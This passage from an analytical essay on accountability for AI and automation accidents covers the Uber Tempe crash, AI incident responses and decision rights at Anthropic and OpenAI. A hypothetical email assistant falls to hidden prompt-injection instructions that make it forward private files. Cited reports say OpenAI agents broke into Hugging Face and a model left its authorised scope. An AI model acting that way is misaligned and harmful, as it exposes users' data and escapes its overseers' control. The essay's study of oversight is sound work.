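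The company also asked drivers to report their own and each other's violations. A driver who admitted to using a phone therefore risked dismissal, which is the problem with punishment that Dekker describes. No colleague had ever reported this driver, and investigators found no sign that a supervisor had watched any of her recordings.

### Decisions above the driver

When the driver began her training, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other, in the passenger seat, recorded anything unusual on a laptop. In September and October 2017 the company moved to one person per car. It told investigators that a new tablet had made the recording simple enough for the driver to do, and that the change was an operational decision that let it run more test cars. The driver then had to look away from the road at times to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague who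 could spot a hazard or object if she used a phone.

The car, a Volvo, came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber switched this off while its own software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. The board accepted that Uber was responding to a technical problem, but found that the company had not replaced everything the Volvo system could do.

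Some people at Uber also knew about a hazard that the software was not designed to handle. On the company's closed training course, drivers practised with motorised pedestrian dummies, some of which crossed outside crosswalks. Drivers told the board that they routinely met people crossing this way on real roads. Uber therefore relied on its drivers to notice pedestrians whose movements its software was not designed to predict. An investigator could criticise this without hindsight, because the training course already existed. The investigator would still need to find out whether the people who designed the software, or those who removed the second person, knew what the trainers knew.

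The evidence that these decisions contributed to Herzberg's death varies in strength. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with the same model of Volvo and a dummy pushing a bicycle. With its standard emergency braking on, the car either stopped in time or hit the dummy at a much lower speed. Uber simulated the crash with a later version of its software and found that the car would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact. This is weaker evidence because engineers had improved the software after learning what went wrong. Nobody could run a similar test of whether a second person in the car would have prevented the crash, since that person might have been looking at a laptop at the time.

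Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. It put two people in each car again, left the Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It avoided the radar interference by changing the frequency of its own equipment. These measures were therefore possible, but by the time the board reported, Uber was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A second person in each car costs much less when there are few cars on the road, so restoring the second person does not prove that Uber could easily have kept two people in every car while expanding its fleet in 2017.

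The board's account is least informative about who made these decisions. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. It gave the safety manager's duties to its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management. Uber called removing the second person from the cars an operational decision, so the official responsible for assessing the risks may also have been the one who wanted more cars on the road. Hopkins recommends separating these jobs to avoid this conflict. The board found the arrangement inadequate but did not explain who had appointed the head of operations to both roles, or whether anyone had assessed the risk of putting drivers in the cars alone.

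### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed three contributing factors at Uber, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against driver complacency. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department.

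Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) reports that the board approved the probable cause by three votes to none. It also quotes the chairman, Robert Sumwalt, who called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first. Sumwalt's remark begins with the company, but the formal finding, which rests on the same evidence, begins with the driver. Anyone who reads only the finding's first line will get a bad-apple account, which the board's full report does not give. NHPR later reported that the board had found the driver's inattention to be "the main cause".

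The board could have declined to name a probable cause, as Judge Moshansky did for the crash at Dryden. Readers would then have had to consider the driver's phone, the disabled brakes and the empty passenger seat together. The board's evidence does not obviously support ranking one of them first. An attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe, and the tests suggest that the Volvo's own brakes might have done the same.

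### The prosecution of the driver

Prosecutors in Tempe's county had a possible conflict of interest, so prosecutors in Yavapai County took the case. A year after the crash, they decided not to charge Uber, writing that they found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (WAMC, *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car*, 2019). The backup driver faced a charge of negligent homicide in 2020, according to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

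Her lawyer argued at the hearing that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. He told the judge that a crash "was not a question of if but when". That overstates the evidence, since Uber had been testing with one person per car for only about five months. But he was right that a lapse by the driver was more dangerous without a second person in the car.

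NHPR ends its report with the driver's criminal record, which was unrelated to driving. Readers can easily mistake such details for an explanation of the crash, which is the fundamental attribution error that Dekker warns about. Nobody published comparable details about the managers who removed the second person, because the official account does not name them.

The prosecution also could not have prompted Uber's safety improvements, because the company had brought back the second person and started monitoring drivers' attention in 2018, two years before the charge. It made those changes after its own reviews, an outside review and meetings with the board's investigators, while Arizona had barred it from testing there. A conviction might still discourage other safety drivers from using their phones, but it gives a company no reason to put a second person in the car.

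Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, sorted the board's findings by Hart's kinds of responsibility. They list four ways Uber contributed to the crash: limited monitoring of drivers, poor risk analysis, the disabled brakes and the lack of a safety culture. They mark legal liability for each as "not tested". Prosecutors had declined to charge the company, and it had settled with Herzberg's family out of court without admitting liability, so no civil court decided what Uber owed to people on the road.

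Ryan and colleagues also had to treat Uber as a single institution, because they found no public material that named the individuals involved. Citing research by Carl Macrae, they report that staff were under pressure to deliver a working car, out of fear for the organisation's survival, and did not feel free to raise safety concerns. They conclude that the poor risk analysis may not have been voluntary, so they hesitate to hold Uber morally responsible for it. That is a fair defence for an engineer whose manager was pressing for results, but applying it to Uber as a whole also excuses whoever applied the pressure, for whom it is a poor defence.

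### When the same crash keeps happening

In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention, ran a red light in California and killed two people in another car. Prosecutors also charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022, in what NHPR describes as probably the first felony case against someone using a partly automated system.

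Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) noticed in *From Incidents to Insights* that journalists blamed Tesla instead when its cars hit parked emergency vehicles while on Autopilot. After one hit a police car in California, a reporter pointed out that it was the third such collision and asked why Tesla was allowed to sell a system it admitted was unfinished.

The repetition probably explains the difference. Inattention seems enough to explain why one driver hits a parked police car, but when several drivers in the same kind of car hit the same kind of obstacle, it is more likely that the system is bad at detecting such obstacles or encourages drivers not to look. Fitts reached his conclusion about cockpit handles similarly, by collecting hundreds of errors. Herzberg's death was the first involving a self-driving test vehicle, so prosecutors had no similar deaths to compare it with. But they could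 have compared the driver with her colleagues, starting with the 18 phone violations.

The reporter addressed the question to Tesla and, by implication, to the regulators who had allowed the system on the road. To go further, an investigator would need to know who at Tesla learned about the first two collisions and what they decided to do before the third.

### How companies respond to AI incidents

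Most AI incidents never get an investigation like the one in Tempe. Richards and colleagues studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm or near misses involving AI. Its founders hoped that developers would learn from one another's failures, as airlines do. Since 2023 its editors have marked reports that contain an official response from an organisation allegedly responsible for the system.

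The researchers downloaded the database in March 2025, when it contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Editors had marked 163 reports as responses, across 48 incidents. The researchers read these and found only five official responses that a developer or deployer had volunteered. The rest mostly contained reactions from victims, politicians and other outsiders, or statements companies gave when journalists or regulators asked.

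The table lists four of the replies that Richards and colleagues describe. The last column gives a question an investigator could ask next.

| Incident | Who replied | Explanation | Next question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist and sexist messages within a day of its launch | A corporate vice president, in a blog post | User studies had gone well, so the next step was a very large audience on Twitter | Who decided against trying a smaller audience first? |
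| Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis | Google, in a post on X | Showing a wide range of people is generally good, but these images were inaccurate | Who approved the launch, and which tests had they seen? |
| *Sports Illustrated* faced accusations of publishing AI-generated articles under invented authors' names | A spokesperson for its publisher | A contractor had supplied the articles and said that people wrote them | How did the publisher check the contractor's work? |
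| Software for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised | A spokesperson for the developer | Customers could adapt the software to their own practice | Had anyone told the hospital that it needed to? |

The publisher and the sepsis developer each pointed to another organisation. They may have been right about what the contractor said and what the hospital could have adjusted. But someone at the publisher chose the contractor, and someone at the developer decided to advertise an error rate. Both replies resemble the American Airlines and Colombian accounts of the Cali crash, in which each side listed real factors but left out its own.

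Microsoft's reply went further, because a senior executive discussed a launch decision under his own name. He wrote that Twitter was "the logical place" to reach a massive group of users. Richards and colleagues object that this makes a disputed choice sound inevitable. Testing a chatbot on more people after a small study may well be sensible, but the next group does not have to be enormous. The executive answered for the decision by explaining it publicly, but in the passage they quote, he did not mention any alternative that Microsoft had considered.

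Richards and colleagues found that all the official replies expressed an intention to learn, but none explained what the company had learned or would do differently. Uber's changes after the Tempe crash were unusually specific by comparison. Unlike most of the companies in the table, Uber also faced questions from federal investigators.

### Does it help to know who was responsible?

Richards and colleagues conclude from the database that being able to identify a company does not make accountability more likely. One known organisation both built and ran the system in 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with responses. The system's builder and user were both unknown in 9.4 percent of all incidents, but in 29 percent of those with responses.

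About 16 of some 430 incidents of the first kind (one in 27) had at least one response, compared with about 14 of some 90 incidents with unknown culprits (roughly one in six). The difference mainly concerns public reaction. Most of the incidents with unknown culprits involved deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), and their "responses" came from parents, police, schools and lawmakers. In one case, students at a New Jersey school circulated fake nude images of female classmates. The people responsible for the images had not explained anything, but the parents' campaign helped persuade lawmakers to propose new laws.

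Timing may also explain some of the gap. Editors began marking responses in 2023, and convincing deepfakes became common only recently, so editors probably looked for responses to a larger share of the deepfake cases than of older incidents at large companies. Richards and colleagues also warn that the database relies on English-language media reports and on a few people who submit most of the entries. The figures therefore describe only the incidents in the database.

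Their individual cases are more useful on whether companies answer for harm. They found seven incidents with responses in which one organisation both built and ran the system and users suffered harm. In three of these, public authorities held the organisation to account, sometimes under existing trading or data laws. Most of the other responses were insubstantial, such as a statement or the temporary removal of a feature. Microsoft opened an official inquiry within a month of harming another organisation, but published only a blog post after Tay harmed users. Two incidents are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit the evidence from Tempe, where Uber explained its decisions to investigators who had the expertise and standing to question them.

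### Comparisons with earlier disasters

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, compare AI companies with the organisations behind earlier disasters. The title refers to a score for how well a model sorts cases into categories, and to Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. Nader objected that car makers blamed crashes on reckless drivers and bad roads and ignored the design of the cars. Kroll and colleagues think that AI companies make a similar mistake when they treat good test scores as proof of safety. They list six lessons that organisations keep failing to learn:

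- Organisations underestimate risks, often because knowledge of them is scattered, as it was before the loss of *Challenger*.
- Growth, profit and schedules outweigh safety, as at Boeing during the development of the 737 MAX.
- Permanent urgency uses up safety margins. The US Navy lost the submarine *Scorpion* after cutting safety work from an overhaul to return it to service sooner.
- People suppress bad news. When an internal test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates could hurt it, the bank changed the assumptions in its model. It collapsed about two and a half years later.
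- Parts that each work as designed can still combine to cause an accident.
- Designers and managers push difficult decisions down to operators or users, who then take the blame when something goes wrong.

Kroll and colleagues call the safety driver in the Uber crash a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the company and its technology. Their second example is a nurse whose job includes checking a medical chatbot. If the chatbot recommends a dangerous drug and the nurse misses it, the hospital blames the nurse.

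The term describes what happened in the Arizona courts well, but it can suggest that the driver had little control. The board's analysis shows that she had more, since an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to react. Kroll and colleagues mention her homicide charge but leave out her later plea to a lesser offence. A fair account has to include both her distraction and Uber's reliance on one person to do a job that people do badly.

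They also claim that the hazards behind such disasters were well known beforehand and that organisations failed to act on them. Not all of their own cases support this. In one, a health-care model used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on other patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. Its developers were worried about bias and still did not see the problem. Vaughan found that the *Challenger* engineers had come to regard the damage to the O-rings as acceptable, which is different from knowing about a danger and ignoring it. At Uber, the trainers knew about pedestrians outside crosswalks, but an investigator could not blame a manager for ignoring this without showing that the manager knew too.

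Kroll and colleagues chose cases that had ended badly, so their six lessons are most useful as a list of places to look. Several point to people with authority over budgets and schedules. An investigator would still need to trace a decision to its effects before blaming an executive at a particular AI company.

They ask what use a safety test is if a company's leaders routinely launch products that fail it. They give no example of such a launch, so the question should not count as evidence about any company. But if such a launch happened, this tracing would be much easier, because the file would contain a dated test result, a warning that predated the harm and a decision to go ahead. An executive who had received the result could hardly claim that the danger was visible only in hindsight.

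Large technology companies already keep records of this kind for another purpose. Their reliability engineers agree with managers in advance how much downtime a service may have, and postpone new features when it exceeds that limit. Senior leaders can often overrule them, but the company must then write a review of what happened. Kroll and colleagues think this works mainly because reliability engineers got senior leaders to commit in advance to protecting the company's reputation for reliability, despite pressure to launch products. They add that where safety runs against a company's own interests, outside forces such as regulation have to impose the commitment. If Uber had required a similar written review before anyone removed the second person from its cars, investigators of the Tempe crash could have learned who approved the change, what that person knew about drivers using their phones,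 and why more test cars seemed worth the risk.

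## Assigning responsibility inside AI companies before an incident

A written review shows who approved a change only if somebody had the job of approving it. The published account of the Tempe crash does not show whose job that was at Uber. A company can prevent this uncertainty by assigning decision rights, which give a person the authority to make a particular decision, such as setting a launch date, and the duty to answer for it. The British rules for senior bankers work similarly.

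Assigning these rights early reduces the effect of hindsight. After a disaster, investigators who don't know whose decision it was have to look for people who could have prevented the harm, and once they know the outcome, almost everyone involved seems to have been able to. If a company records in January that the chief executive sets launch dates after reading the test results, an investigator in June can check whether she read them, and the answer doesn't depend on how the launch went. Hindsight can still distort judgments about whether she chose well, and investigators may still look no further than the named person, as they may have done at TSB.

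At an AI company, at least five decisions affect safety directly: when to launch a model, how much staff and computing power to give safety work, how much risk to accept, whether to launch after a bad test result, and whether to pause.

### Decision rights at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives most of these decisions to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Under this policy, the company publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the RSO decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with the plans that depend on it. They then send their decision, the report and colleagues' criticisms of it to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body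 that helps choose the directors.

The board and the Trust therefore usually hear about a decision after the two officers have made it. They have to approve a Risk Report only when a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. A marginal risk analysis is the argument that a company's models add relatively little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous.

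| Decision | Who holds it under the policy | Checks and records |
|---|---|---|
| Launch date | Nobody by name, but the chief executive and RSO approve deployment plans | A separate published analysis if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones |
| Staff and computing power for safety | The RSO oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources", with no stated budget | Public safety goals, on which Anthropic grades itself |
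| Acceptable risk | The chief executive and RSO | A written explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks |
| Launching after a bad test result | The chief executive and RSO, with no fixed score that blocks a launch | Test results and reasoning in a Risk Report |
| Pausing | Nobody by name, but Anthropic must delay in two situations that depend on its rivals | The board approves changes to these commitments |

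The written explanation of acceptable risk would probably help an investigator most, because the two officers have to give their reasons before anyone knows the outcome. At least 200 employees receive the full report, so it would be hard to rewrite it quietly afterwards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also describes how the company reviews models before its own staff use them. Internal use can be dangerous well before a public launch.

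The policy gives less help to people who object. Staff can anonymously report a possible breach of it, and if the report concerns the RSO, at least one board member must be able to receive it. An engineer who thinks a launch complies with the policy but is unwise can instead criticise the draft Risk Report. The board will see that criticism, but normally after the decision. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each launch, so an objection to one launch date may not belong in any report.

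It is also unclear who decides whether a comparison with rivals has played a major role. The RSO's duties include making judgment calls about what the policy means, so the RSO may end up deciding whether their own decision needs the board's approval. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

### Decision rights at OpenAI

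OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, assigns safety advice and decisions to different people. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for new models. Leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group also assesses how much risk remains with the safeguards in place and advises leadership on whether the model is safe enough to launch.

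The board committee has the authority to delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns, according to an update on OpenAI's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). If leaders reject the advisory group's recommendation and the committee lets the release go ahead, an investigator would have a dated warning from specialists, the leaders' decision to reject it, and a second group that could have stopped the launch. This depends on the advisory group putting a specific warning in writing.

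OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet laws in California and the European Union, requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Suppose OpenAI accepted a model's risks because its filters stopped nearly all requests for help with weapons, and wrote that an easy way around the filters would change its assessment. If users later found such a workaround, an investigator could check when OpenAI learned about it and what the company did next. The investigator would be judging OpenAI by a standard the company had set before the harm.

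The framework is less helpful on what happens after an incident. OpenAI's response teams have to determine "the root cause", and the company may hold a retrospective if it thinks one is needed. Dekker's objection to root causes applies here. A team that finds a badly configured server can close its investigation without asking who set the deadline for configuring it or why nobody checked the work.

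OpenAI has also moved safety duties between people and teams. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that the head of preparedness left that post and that the company consolidated safety governance under the advisory group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. A later entry in the OECD's incident database, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team and gave the work to other groups. The entry is an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence about the details.

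A company spokesperson defended the one-year terms as balancing continuity with fresh perspectives. But an investigator studying a two-year-old decision might find that the adviser has changed jobs and the team no longer exists. The Frontier Governance Framework lists the Head of Preparedness among the people who can propose changes to it. When a company abolishes a post like that, it needs to record who takes over each duty so that none is left unassigned.

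### What outside rules require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both require companies to document how they manage severe risks. To comply, OpenAI publishes its framework, writes reports on its models and has a procedure for telling the authorities about serious incidents. At least every six months, it decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

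The section of OpenAI's framework on responsibility for managing these risks names two companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU code. The Irish company's board of directors oversees the risks for EU purposes. A regulator can therefore tell which company to contact, but readers have to turn to the Preparedness Framework to learn who accepts a risk on the company's behalf. A British bank, in contrast, has to name the senior manager responsible.

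The framework mainly covers models OpenAI has released, and covers internal use only in some cases. Anthropic may have a similar gap. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote alongside its main policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, the decision to let staff use a powerful new model depends on the company's voluntary policy.

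One outside rule does apply to individuals. When OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from it. The most important, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), is that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity when they make safety and security decisions. A director who opposed a safety delay because it would upset investors would break this rule. The breach would be hard to prove because it depends on the director's reasons, which board minutes often leave out.

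In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed an accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). A board committee could give engineers someone senior to take objections to, and an auditor could check that the company keeps records of its decisions. The accord is voluntary, though, so a company that ignored it would face criticism but no legal penalty.

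### The race defence

Leaders of AI companies can answer the substitution test with the race defence. They can argue that anyone else in the job would have done the same, because rivals would have overtaken a more cautious company.

Anthropic made a version of this argument when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. The company had previously committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a delay if the company could not put stronger safeguards in place immediately, but required it to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. The new policy contains no unconditional promise to stop. Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on every developer. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set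 the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could largely automate AI research. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, so it would lose relatively little by delaying. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that its own is safe, so no careless rival could take advantage of the delay. Anthropic makes no such promise when a less careful rival is close behind, which is when an executive would use the race defence.

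Events later in 2026 count against the strongest version of the defence. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

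OpenAI's leaders were therefore able to hold back a model after a bad test result, even while competing with other companies. But these pauses came after security incidents, when the public expected the companies to act and rivals had problems of their own. NASA also found it easier to scale back its goals just after losing *Columbia*.

Anthropic's next delay is better evidence of discretion. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes an announcement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) and the security around it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He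 also wrote that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would use up nearly half of it.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, after dozens had already moved from teams such as pretraining. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models.

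Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The blogger still believes the company delayed something, because it had told investors about the delay in its share offering documents, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also released two new models ten days before its shares began trading in November, so the delay did not affect the products it was about to sell. Amodei has proposed a law that would put independent evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees, which would let them see both dates.

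A pause is also weak evidence of discretion if the company had little choice about it. thezvi thinks other considerations, some of them hidden from the public, forced Anthropic to make several of the sacrifices that Amodei cites in its favour. For example, a company that lacked the computing power to start training in November would lose nothing by announcing a delay.

If the delay was voluntary, it is still compatible with dropping the pledge, because a company that cannot promise to stop regardless of what its rivals do may be able to stop for six weeks. Anthropic (2026) added a sentence to its policy in April clarifying that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Removing the pledge therefore made its executives responsible for more, because a chief executive who stopped under the old policy could point to a rule, while under the new one the choice to stop or continue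 is usually the executives' own.

The race defence gets stronger as the proposed delay gets longer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that reducing the risks to a very low level would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a long slowdown would probably require an international agreement. If he is right, no chief executive could gain that much time alone, and it would be unfair to blame one for failing to. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

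Amodei wants governments to change the conditions under which AI companies compete. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes his earlier essay, from September, as a call for a slowdown. In November he proposed requiring companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and letting regulators block releases. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, disagreed about the slowdown. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that he implied an industry-wide one was unnecessary and cited his company's decision to hold back its own model.

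The two men disagree about coordination, but each says that his company delayed a model for safety reasons while competing with the other. Either would find it hard to argue later that competition ruled out a delay of a week or a month. Amodei (2026) also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it".

Critics find Anthropic inconsistent about how much it matters to be ahead. Calvin complains about the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". But Amodei also defends a strategy of setting an example that other companies feel pressure to copy, and thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that by Amodei's account a company can do this from second place. If so, falling slightly behind would damage safety less than people who make the race defence assume.

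Executives can make the race defence, that competitors forced a decision, easier to check by writing it down before they decide. When Anthropic relies on a marginal risk analysis, its Risk Report has to compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic can also use the reports to signal that the whole industry's risk is unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. The defence is much weaker if an executive raises it only after an accident and the file on the decision doesn't mention competitors.

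### A launch moved forward by a week

A hypothetical AI company plans to launch an assistant that reads and answers its users' email. Testers send it messages with hidden instructions, such as an order to forward private files to a stranger, and count how often it follows them. They plan 40 attempts each working day from 1 to 19 June, or 600 in all, before a launch on 22 June. On 2 June a rival announces that it will launch a similar assistant on 16 June. The chief executive wants to launch on 15 June, which leaves time for only 400 attempts.

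The company settled everyone's part in such a decision the year before.

| Person or group | Part in setting the launch date | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Decides, and can overrule the safety lead | Written reasons, including what the company knows about the rival |
| Safety lead | Advises, and can hold the launch until the chief executive overrules the hold in writing | A recommendation and at least one alternative |
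| Engineers | Estimate what shorter tests could miss, and can object directly to the board | The estimate and any objections |
| Board | Receives the file before the launch and can stop it | Minutes of what the directors read and decided |

On 3 June the engineers write that if one hidden instruction in 200 works, a test of 600 attempts would miss the problem about 5 percent of the time (0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and a test of 400 about 13 percent (0.995⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). The safety lead holds the launch. She recommends keeping the original date or, failing that, limiting the assistant to 1,000 users for the first week. The chief executive overrules her the next day, writing that the rival would win customers who might never switch back. The directors receive the file on 5 June and do not intervene.

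The testers find nothing in 400 attempts, and the assistant launches on 15 June. In July, criminals use hidden instructions to steal files from thousands of users. Later tests show that about one attempt in 200 succeeds.

An investigator could conclude from the file that the chief executive chose the earlier date, knew that shorter tests were more likely to miss a fault, and had two alternatives. The 200 cancelled attempts would have had about a 63 percent chance of revealing the fault (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The investigator could also recommend a change that would bind the next chief executive, such as a limited first week after any shortened test. Together, these findings and the recommendation are enough to name the chief executive in the report. The report should also name the directors, because they had the same figures and could have stopped the launch.

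The investigator could not conclude that the chief executive knew about the fault, because nobody did. The file also would not prove that the earlier date caused the theft. The extra week of testing might not have revealed the fault, and even if it had, the engineers might not have managed to fix it. If later tests had shown that only one attempt in 2,000 succeeds, the cancelled attempts would have had about a 10 percent chance of finding the fault, and the change of date would explain much less.

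The file would narrow the question to whether another chief executive would have accepted a one-week delay or a limited launch, although it would not answer that question either. Anthropic accepted a six-week delay. A small company might lose more from a week's delay than Anthropic would, and if that was the reason for not waiting, the chief executive could have written it down on 4 June.

At the end of the year, the board can also use such files to review every shortened test, including those before launches that went well. If tests were shortened before six of the year's ten launches, the directors would learn that the practice is common before a theft occurs.

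Anthropic's own safety policy required evaluations every three months, and in 2024 staff finished one set three days late. Anthropic said the extra days had produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A sceptic could say the company missed a safety deadline and then relaxed it. Outsiders can debate this because Anthropic published the lapse and its reasons, but they have only its word that the risk was minimal.

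### A safety lead without authority

The investigation would probably go differently if the email company had done no more than appoint a safety lead and make her responsible for safe launches. The investigator would find that somebody had changed a date in a shared calendar, that people remembered the discussion differently, and that the safety lead had signed the launch form. She would be the obvious person to blame, although she could not have moved the date.

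This safety lead sees and understands the test results, but she cannot affect the launch, so she does not meet what Dobbe, following Leveson, calls the action condition. Blaming her for the launch would repeat the mismatch between responsibility and authority that the Texas City operator faced, even though she is much more senior than he was.

The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only recommend, so an investigator should judge them by the quality of their advice, and judge the leaders by what they did with it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has more power, because the company's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the RSO's approval as well as the chief executive's. But the policy does not specify what happens if the two disagree, or who can dismiss the RSO. If the chief executive can do so alone, an RSO who refuses to approve a launch may soon be replaced by someone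 more willing to approve it.

Kroll and colleagues recommend senior posts for safety staff and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for flaws in plans. They also warn that companies can carry out risk management for its own sake, without reducing risk. A senior title is therefore poor evidence that a safety lead has influence. A board could check how often her advice has changed a launch date, a safeguard or the number of testers. If she has reviewed 20 launches and changed none, either all 20 plans were sound or her colleagues ignore her. The board could find out which by reading her written recommendations.

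Those recommendations also protect her. At the email company, the launch form could have one line for her advice and another for the chief executive's decision. She would sign to confirm that she had recommended waiting, and he would sign to confirm that he had read her advice and decided to launch anyway.
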